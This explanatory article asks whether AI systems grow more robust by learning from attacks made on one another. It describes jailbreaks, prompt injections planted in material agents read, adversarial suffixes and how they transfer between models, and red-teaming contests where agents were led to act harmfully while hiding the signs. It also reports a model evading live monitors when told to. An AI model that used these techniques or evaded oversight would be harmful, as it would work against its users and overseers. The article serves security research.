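# Do AI systems become more robust by learning from attacks on one another?

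## What does it mean for AI systems to learn from each other's attacks?

An attack on an AI system is an input designed to make the system do something its developer or user does not want. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and the defences against them, is older than chatbots. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming used one spam filter to work out which words would get a junk email past another.

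An attack that beats one AI system will sometimes beat others, including systems from rival companies whose internal workings the attacker has never seen. Developers can take advantage of this through collective learning, which means collecting attacks that worked on other systems and using them to harden their own. Stopping a known attack is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether collective learning makes a system robust, meaning hard to break with attacks that nobody has tried on it yet.

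### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich.

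To find the changes they treated the attack as a minimisation problem. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$ of the attacker's choosing, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that does the job:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel of $x+r$ staying inside the range a real image can have. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. Ordinary noise has nothing like the same effect. On handwritten digits, random distortion strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while far smaller tailored changes brought it down to zero.

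Attackers usually use words to attack language models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss its detective novels without ever naming the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks directly, but the reader jailbreaks it by drawing it into a role-playing game in which it reveals the name.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as reading web pages or sending email. A prompt injection consists of hostile instructions, often hidden in material an agent reads, that make it act against its user or operator. For example, a cook might ask an agent to summarise a recipe page where the owner has planted text that only the agent will notice. The text makes the agent praise a brand of saucepan in its summary, which cheats the cook through no fault of their own.

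Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to instructions from someone more trusted, so a user can inject too. The narrower definition is more useful because the two attacks have different victims and are tested differently. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injections as separate findings.

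### The layers of a current system

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, and current models have several layered safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists three: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring the reasoning it produces before it answers.

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with the desired responses, or rewards it for declining, until it declines unprompted. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests by risk, and set them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin. When a classifier is triggered, a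 less capable model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and more than 95% of sessions never needed it, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic can adjust the margin after release. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85%.

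Monitoring covers what the first two layers miss. Some of it happens after the conversation, when a company searches its records for signs of abuse, and some of it happens live. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions as it works and stop a task that looks unauthorised. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade live monitors when testers told it to.

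Because of the layers, an attack that breaks a model may not break the system around it. Two companies' models may have much the same weakness, but an attack that works at the first company may fail at the second because the second company's classifier catches the request before it reaches the model.

### Success rates, adaptive attacks and transfer

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. If an attacker tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times and gets each through exactly once, the success rate is 2% counted by attempt and 100% counted by request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, distinguishes the two, covering 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Its testers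 also had every apparent success judged a second time, which is sensible when the first judge is a program that may mistake a useless answer for a harmful one.

Some jailbreaks work on only one request, whereas a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them.

It also matters a great deal whether the attacker can react to the defence. A static attack, such as a prompt from a published collection of old jailbreaks, does not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises until it beats the defence. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Two of the 12 try to stop prompt injections by marking up or repeating parts of the prompt so that the model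 sticks to the user's task. Against these two, static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate of adaptive attacks is therefore the better test of a developer's claim that its system has learned to resist attacks.

Developers keep held-out attacks out of training and use them only to test whether a defence generalises. A held-out attack is new to the defence, but nobody has designed it to beat that defence, so it is a harder test than an old attack and a much easier one than an attack tailored by a determined opponent.

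Transfer is what happens when an attack made against one model (the source) also works on another (the target) without being adapted to it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) frames it with an original model, a new model and a criterion for what counts as a jailbreak. Write $f_s$ for the source, $f_t$ for the target, and let $c$ be 1 when a judge deems an answer a successful attack and 0 when not. For a set of attacks that somebody built using only the source, a natural transfer rate is

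$$T=\frac{\text{number of attacks } p \text{ with } c(f_s(p))=1 \text{ and } c(f_t(p))=1}{\text{number of attacks } p \text{ with } c(f_s(p))=1}.$$

A jailbreak is universal if it works across many requests, even if only on one model, and transferable if it works across models, even if only for one request.

Attacks transferred between models in the first experiments. Szegedy and colleagues tested images that fooled one small digit classifier on others and recorded error rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Jailbreaks also transfer unevenly. The most transferable attack in *SoK* (2026), a comparative study, succeeded about 43% of the time on average across other models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that jailbreaks tuned on open models do not transfer reliably to proprietary ones.

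### Four ways of learning

The most direct way is to train on attacks made against other models. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them. Developers gather attacks that worked somewhere, attach the response the model should have given, and train on the pairs. The idea dates back to early work on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of such examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data of a small digit classifier. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% for a network of that size trained with the best conventional methods. However, they used the network's own adversarial examples, and the improvement was in accuracy on ordinary digits, not resistance to attack. Defences that train language models on collected attacks make a stronger assumption, that a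 varied enough collection will protect against attacks outside it. Vassilev and colleagues also note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

A developer can also train its model directly against an opponent. This usually involves an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker writes a jailbreak, the target responds, and the judge scores the response. That score is the attacker's reward. If the target is then trained on the jailbreaks that succeeded, both models change from round to round. Unlike a fixed collection of old attacks, the attacker keeps searching for weaknesses that remain after the target's latest round of training.

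Developers can update a safety classifier from observed attacks without changing the main model. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes a process in which automated agents invent attacks and send them through the live classifier. Verified misses go into the next round of training, along with legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if it catches at least as large a share of attacks as before and keeps false positives within a set limit. Without that limit, a classifier could pass by blocking everything. OpenAI's equivalent work includes a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock and, before a release, retests against all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The retests guard against losing defenses to old attacks, but they don't measure how the system will do against new ones.

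Finally, companies can share reports and data, which may include the attack itself, a description of it, or only a severity rating. Anthropic, Google and other firms have been working on a common rating since the summer of 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* covers the draft that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published in November. A report improves protection only if the company that receives it acts on it, for example by training a model or adjusting a classifier, so sharing supplies material for the other kinds of learning.

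### What "collectively more robust" can mean

If AI systems as a group become "more robust", that could mean that the average system is harder to break, that the weakest system an attacker can reach is harder to break, or that fewer systems are vulnerable to the same attack.

The average is the natural thing to report, and it may be the least interesting to an attacker, who is free to shop around. FAR.AI makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and its results from July 2026 bear it out. Using the same toolkit on four leading models, its testers estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 the answer was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain they tried. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol they found none, and put the price above $14,000. If Anthropic and OpenAI had doubled that price, the average would have gone up and somebody with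 $58 to spend would not have noticed. (OpenAI has since replaced Sol. By a different measure, the share of requests refused in its own cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra reached 91.5%, against 59% for Sol.)

Shared failure is harder to see because it doesn't show up in any one system's score. Suppose three companies each run one system, and there are three attacks. At first, each company uses a filter it built itself. Then they pool their attack records, train one filter on them, and all switch to it. Company C had never spotted attack 3 in its logs, so the pool does not contain it. The figures are invented, and each is the share of attempts with one attack that succeed against one system.

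| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, attack 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Separate filters, attack 2 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Separate filters, attack 3 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Shared filter, attack 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared filter, attack 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared filter, attack 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average success rate falls from 40% to 30%, so the typical system is harder to break. An attacker who uses the best attack on the most vulnerable system succeeds 80% of the time both before and after the switch. But a single attack is now much more likely to break all three systems. Before the switch, attack 3 was a problem only for C, because the old filters at A and B happened to catch most of it. If the outcomes are independent, one try on each system would have broken all three with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%. After the switch, the probability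 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even though each company's system has improved on average.

### The puzzle

Suppose company B receives a report of an attack that broke company A's model. The report is useful to B only if the attack, or a close variant of it, could have worked on B's system. Otherwise, B gains nothing by learning from it and may block more harmless requests, since each addition to a filter tends to catch some. But if the attack could have worked on B, the attacker could use it on B too, until B finishes its fix.

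People are already studying how attacks transfer between models, both to break models and to defend them. A September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that then worked on the most advanced systems. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* considers transfer in the opposite direction, from large models to small ones, and examines whether a defender could use it by running small models as a check before the main one.

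When the transfer rate $T$ is 0, nobody can reuse an attack or learn from one. At $T=1$, a single report could protect every system and a single leak could break them all. A higher $T$ therefore raises the stakes for both attackers and defenders without obviously favouring either. Defenders could gain an advantage if fixes spread faster than attacks, or if each fix covers a whole family of attacks and so blocks more than the attacker found. If a fix stops only the exact attack in the report, an adaptive attacker needs only one revision to succeed. $T$ can also change over time. Companies that train on the same attacks may end up with systems that miss the same things, as A, B and C did, which would make later attacks transfer better.

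## Do attacks found on one model work on others?

Some attacks work on other models, but many don't. Researchers have measured transfer rates from near zero to above 80%, sometimes within one experiment. The rate depends on the kind of attack, the model it came from and, more than it should, how the researchers counted transfers.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one small classifier often fooled others. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that attacks could also transfer between quite different kinds of machine learning, such as from neural networks to decision trees. Their attacks also worked on Amazon and Google classifiers that the researchers could only query. The same year, Yanpei Liu and colleagues tested large networks on ordinary photographs. Attacks meant only to make a classifier wrong transferred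 easily, but attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label rarely did. Building an attack against several networks at once, called an ensemble, helped it transfer.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used an ensemble, this time to attack chatbots, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an optimiser to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model more likely to comply with the harmful request they follow. They optimised the suffixes on small models from the open Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests not used in the optimisation. The table gives the share of those requests that got a harmful answer.

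| Target | No attack | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any one of four suffixes gets through, which favours the attacker. For PaLM 2, Google's model, the team also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Even so, a single optimised string not tuned on GPT-3.5 made it comply nearly half the time, up from almost never. The attacks barely affected Claude 2, although Anthropic had also made Claude 1.

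The companies have long since replaced all five models. *SoK* provides the closest recent comparison, testing a later attack from the same family by aiming it at each model in turn. The attack succeeded with 95% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, but with only 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The improvement is uneven, since the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which are about as recent.

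### Optimised attacks that failed to transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models. They built three new suffixes against each group of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, so harmful answers that a model would have given anyway did not count. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. The average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models.

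The developers of the most resistant models had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer, whereas the more vulnerable models had mostly just imitated examples of good answers. So Meade and colleagues built suffixes directly against six of the resistant models, singly and in pairs, but these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes built for the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

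However, those suffixes were weak to begin with, which makes it hard to learn much about transfer from them. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes that the team had built for that model raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Meade and colleagues argue that transfer is unreliable, because most runs of the optimiser did not yield a suffix that worked on most other models. They don't think this contradicts the 2023 result. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but gave neither finding much weight because OpenAI could have patched the models or put filters around them without telling anybody. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), replaced "not universal" in the abstract with "not consistently transferable", which is a better description.

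Image attacks transferred even less well. A specially optimised image can jailbreak a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models of this kind. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, whether or not it had gone through safety training. The image had no effect on any other model, including those that shared the same vision component or underlying language model. The team then optimised images against eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all the models in its group and none outside it.

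In one study, researchers found that image attacks transferred only between very similar models. They took four models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data, built an image to attack one, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. The image raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect faded with further training. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, and that model scored about 30% with no attack. Transfer was strong only when the image was built to attack eight models that were all very similar to the target, and an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a company's private model.

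A company would gain little from a rival's report of one of these attacks. The image in the report would not have worked on the company's own system, and even if it had, the next round of ordinary training might have made it stop working.

Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that none existed. Two years later, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported image jailbreaks that transfer strongly both to other models and to other harmful requests. It attributes the earlier failures to attacks that fitted one source model too closely. A failure to find transfer applies only to the attack methods of its time, and later methods may succeed.

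### Two competitions between people and agents

People who write attacks by hand, mostly in ordinary language, have had far more success across models than those optimisers did. The best evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security and runs public contests with prize money for breaking AI agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Automated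 judges assessed each claimed success, and human experts reviewed appeals.

In one contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on AI models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Attackers repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of harmful behaviour the contest covered. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%.

To study transfer, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, up to five for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two of the 19 models that had not been in the contest. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and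 in 33% on both Command R and Llama 3.3 70B, three models from different companies.

The organisers also noticed that attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the rest, while the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any other model. Models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways.

A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes a three-week contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. This time participants could only plant instructions in one piece of outside material, such as an email, a web page or a file of code. In most scenarios they had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final message to the user. After removing duplicates, the organisers had about 272,000 attempts,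 of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation up to where their text was inserted, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models, and ran most models without extended reasoning. The 0.5% and 8.5% therefore probably overstate how often one-shot attacks of this kind would succeed in real use.

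### Which way attacks travel

Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks from each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against the 13 models from the contest, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models that could not process images received a slightly smaller set.

The result is a grid called the transfer matrix. Each row is a source model and each column is a target model. Each cell shows what share of the attacks that broke the source in the contest also worked on the target. Transfer is not symmetrical, and swapping the source and the target changes this share greatly.

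| Source of the attacks | Attacks rerun | Worked on Claude Opus 4.5 | Worked on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of tries on each of the other models. The 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a reported success rate of 0% on Opus 4.5, which, allowing for rounding, means at most one worked. Attacks transferred easily from more robust models to less robust ones, but hardly at all in the other direction.

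Some of that 44–81% may reflect easy scenarios, but the strength of the attacks matters too. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so all 44 of its attacks come from those 13. They are probably easier for attackers in general, since even a robust model failed in them. But if only the scenario mattered, attacks found on Qwen3 VL should also have worked on Opus 4.5 in those scenarios. About a hundred of Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks would fall there if they were spread evenly, and at most one worked on Opus 4.5.

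The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 59%. The range is wider if a few skilled people wrote most of the attacks, which is likely because the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. The direction of the asymmetry is still reliable, because the gradient appears throughout the matrix and also appeared in the 2025 contest.

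The transfer rate $T$ in the previous section was for one source and one target. The matrix shows that $T$ can be over one half from A to B and zero from B to A. Companies can therefore gain unequally from one another's attacks, depending on how well those attacks transfer to their own models.

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the contest. The 276 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL would have taught Anthropic almost nothing about Opus 4.5's weaknesses, while between 5 and 23 of the 454 attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 would have worked on it. Anthropic's most useful source would have been its own smaller model, Sonnet 4.5, with at least 15 working attacks out of 150. Alibaba would have learned much more from attacks on other companies' models. About 19 or more of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 should have worked on Qwen3 VL, and some attacks on each of the other robust models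 would have worked too.

So learning from other companies' attacks looks most valuable to the developers of the weakest systems, which are the ones an attacker who compares systems will choose. It offers much less to the developer of the most robust system, who has to find most of its weaknesses itself. Robustness also doesn't follow capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

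The most useful attacks are also the scarcest. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 with a success rate of 0.5%, or around 60 working attacks. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a success rate of 8.5%, or more than 1,600 working attacks. An exchange that pooled every attack it received would therefore consist mostly of attacks on weak models. This happened with the set of 2,679 attacks, of which only 44 (less than 2%) were found on Opus 4.5.

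The same asymmetry helps attackers. An attack that breaks the strongest model has a good chance of breaking all the others, so a leak of those 44 attacks would do far more damage than a leak of the 276. The organisers seem to have considered this, because the 95 attacks they released to the public had worked on Qwen but on no closed model.

The organisers looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and all presented the situation to the agent as a kind of simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a developer had received just one of these attacks and managed to block the whole group, that would have removed one way of attacking the agent in about half the scenarios.

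Newer models have held up better against the stored attacks. Of these attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 53% for Qwen3 VL and 2.5% for Opus 4.5. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped Kimi K2 a little, lowering the rate from 35% to 30%. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.5, including Claude Fable 5. Gray Swan plans to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which it will need to do to keep the figures relevant.

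### Some families of attack travel better

The Gray Swan contests pooled whatever attacks participants came up with. *SoK* sorts jailbreaks by how they work and compares 13 of them. The researchers built prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and ran them on three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B).

They report two figures for each attack. One is the share of prompts that worked on the target, which they write $\eta$. The other is the transfer ratio, which divides that by $\alpha$, the attack's success rate on the source:

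$$\gamma=\frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the attack works as well on the target as on the source. The table gives both figures for each family, averaged over pairs of models.

| Family of attack | Attacks tested | Success on target ($\eta$) | Transfer ratio ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by a model's output probabilities | 1 | 43% | 0.46 |
| Human-designed strategies, such as persuasion or a disguised task | 4 | 11–36% | 0.42–2.62 |
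| Gradual steering over several turns | 1 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Prompts written and refined by another language model | 2 | 28% and 30% | 1.34 and 0.65 |
| Small edits to the text of a request | 2 | 4% and 23% | 0.42 and 1.32 |
| Quirks of particular models, such as weak handling of some languages | 2 | 4% and 19% | 0.14 and 0.95 |
| Variations on ready-made templates | 1 | 8% | 0.31 |

Attacks that exploit habits common to most language models, such as following instructions and completing the task at hand, did best on average. Attacks on the peculiarities of one model did badly. However, success rates vary so much within the families of attacks that have several members that an attack's family is only a rough guide to how well it works. In the strategy family, one attack worked on 36% of tries and another on 11%.

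The ratios above 1 look odd, because they mean that an attack did better on a model it wasn't made for. The attack that worked on only 11% of tries has the highest ratio of all, 2.62. To see how this can happen, let $T$ be the share of attacks that work on the target among those that worked on the source, as before, and let $T'$ be the share that work on the target among those that *failed* on the source. Then

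$$\eta=\alpha T+(1-\alpha)T',\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=T+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,T'.$$

When an attack rarely works on the source, $\alpha$ is small and the second term can become large. In the main tests in *SoK*, the attack with the ratio of 2.62 worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.5% of the time. With $\alpha=0.025$, the second term is $39T'$, so the ratio rises by 3.9 if a tenth of the failed prompts work on a weaker model.

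Averaging the ratios lets a few such pairs dominate. Dividing the average success rate on the targets by the average on the four source models is more informative. Using the source rates from the main tests, this lowers the attack's ratio from 2.62 to about 0.44. The ratios for the other two attacks that were above 1 fall to about 0.73 and 0.52, so all three attacks succeed less often, on average, on the targets than on the source models.

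The researchers' explanation is that a prompt written for a well-defended model can fail on that model and still work on a weaker one. This fits the formula, since it means that $T'$ is well above zero when the target is weak. It also fits the Gray Swan matrix, and adds to it by suggesting that even failed attacks on a strong model may be worth passing on to the developer of a weak one.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* reports that a jailbreak generated by an automated system for Llama 3 70B also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which has less than one five-hundredth as many parameters. This single example doesn't show how often attacks transfer, but it suggests that transferring them from large models to small ones may require very little skill from the attacker.

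All three targets in *SoK* are open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The attack at the top of the table transferred to them 43% of the time, but it failed when used directly against o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ranking of the families may hold for the strongest commercial systems, but the percentages surely don't.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the gap between "almost no transfer" and "81%" comes from the choice of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, so they measured something close to $T$. Meade and colleagues counted every suffix their optimiser produced, including those that didn't work on the source, so they measured something close to $\eta$.

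Transfer rates can differ greatly depending on whether they count all attacks or only those that worked on the source model. Suppose a method works on its source 4% of the time, half of those successes also work on the target, and none of the failures do. The transfer rate is 2% across all attacks, which looks like no transfer, but 50% across the successes. Both rates are correct, but an attacker choosing a method needs the first, while the second matters more to a company that has learned of a successful attack on a competitor and wonders whether to worry.

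But the contests don't measure that second figure cleanly, because participants could carry ideas from one model to the next. A person might develop an attack on Kimi K2, adjust it until it worked on GPT-5, and submit it there. The attack is then listed in the matrix only under GPT-5, although it was partly developed on Kimi K2. This is not transfer in the strict sense, because the attack was adapted to the target. Dziemian and colleagues accept that reusing ideas this way may inflate their rates, and they saw successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jump when participants discovered templates that worked widely. They also removed duplicates only within each pairing of model and scenario, so the same text submitted successfully against two models would appear in both rows and count as transferring each way.

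A contest can avoid this by hiding the target. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes one for models that drive cars. Teams first tuned their attacks on a model they knew, and the 21 that qualified then had their attacks scored on models they could not see. In this design, any success in the second phase has to come from transfer.

Language models answer with some randomness, so an attack that worked once may not work again. Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same models they had broken. The Claude and GPT models had some of the highest rerun success rates, which the organisers report only as 50% or more. Participants averaged about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging, so some of the recorded successes were probably lucky.

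The natural baseline for each row of the matrix is therefore not 100% but its rerun rate, which is how often the attacks work again on their source model. If attacks work 60% of the time on their source model, a 50% transfer rate means they work nearly as well on the other model. By this measure, the attacks from Opus 4.5 transfer almost completely to other models. Each attack ran only once per model, though, so the individual cells are noisy.

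The studies also define success differently. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. Meade and colleagues say that the earlier work judged this by searching answers for particular strings of words, which is brittle because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be useless. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to spot harmful content. When *SoK* compared automated judges with human experts on 300 examples, Llama Guard's attack success rate was off by 8.33 percentage points, compared with 11.66 for a language model given a simple yes-or-no prompt and 0.34 for a panel of several models. An error of 8 points is small relative to a measured rate of 87%, but larger than a rate of 5%.

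The 2026 Gray Swan contest had a strict measure of success because an attack counted only if it left no visible signs. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the reported success rate is 8.5% because about half of those attempts left visible signs. For Opus 4.5, the rule disqualified roughly three quarters of the attempts that produced the harmful action. If only the action counted, every model would look weaker than the published figures suggest, but the size of the gap varies from model to model and does not consistently follow robustness.

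Transfer also depends on what the attacker alters. In an experiment with image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found strong evidence that changes to the input image transfer, but little or no evidence that changes to a network's internal representations do. Filters matter too. Dziemian and colleagues tested models with filters switched off, whereas the 2023 and 2024 tests of GPT-4 ran against a live commercial service with whatever protections OpenAI had added. The transfer rate between models without filters measures how much weakness the models share. The rate between complete products is presumably lower, and the contests did not measure it.

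Finally, every rerun described here is a static attack. Opus 4.5 stopped 97.5% of the 2,679 stored attacks, but it might stop a smaller share of attempts by someone who started from those attacks and kept revising them. Gray Swan now tests new models in roughly that way, starting from attacks that people found on their predecessors and rivals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from its public contests. Shade gets up to 200 attempts at each scenario.

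## Why do some attacks transfer and others not?

An attack transfers only if the target model shares the weakness that the attack exploited in the source model. In the Gray Swan contests, some pairs of models shared many weaknesses and others shared almost none. Researchers first studied why in image classifiers, where an attack is a small numerical change that they can measure exactly. They later studied it in language models.

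### Directions that fool two classifiers at once

A greyscale image with 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and altering the pixels moves the point. A classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. An attacker looks for a small change to the image that moves the point across a boundary.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the directions in which such a step works. Let $g$ be the direction, one unit long, in which the classifier's error grows fastest, and let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be unit steps at right angles to one another. Each step achieves a fraction $r_i\cdot g$ of the best possible effect. If a fraction $\alpha$ is enough to fool the classifier, then

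$$k\alpha^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i\cdot g)^2\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

So if a fifth of the strongest attack's effect is enough, up to 25 perpendicular directions work. This calculation treats the error as growing linearly, which is only roughly true of a real network.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested two small networks that read handwritten digits. For the average digit, changing the image in any of about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the first network, and about 25 of those directions also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Later work tends to quote the figure of 25, which applies only to that pair of networks. Two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, shared only about 2 directions out of 15, although random mixtures still fooled the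 second one 63% of the time.

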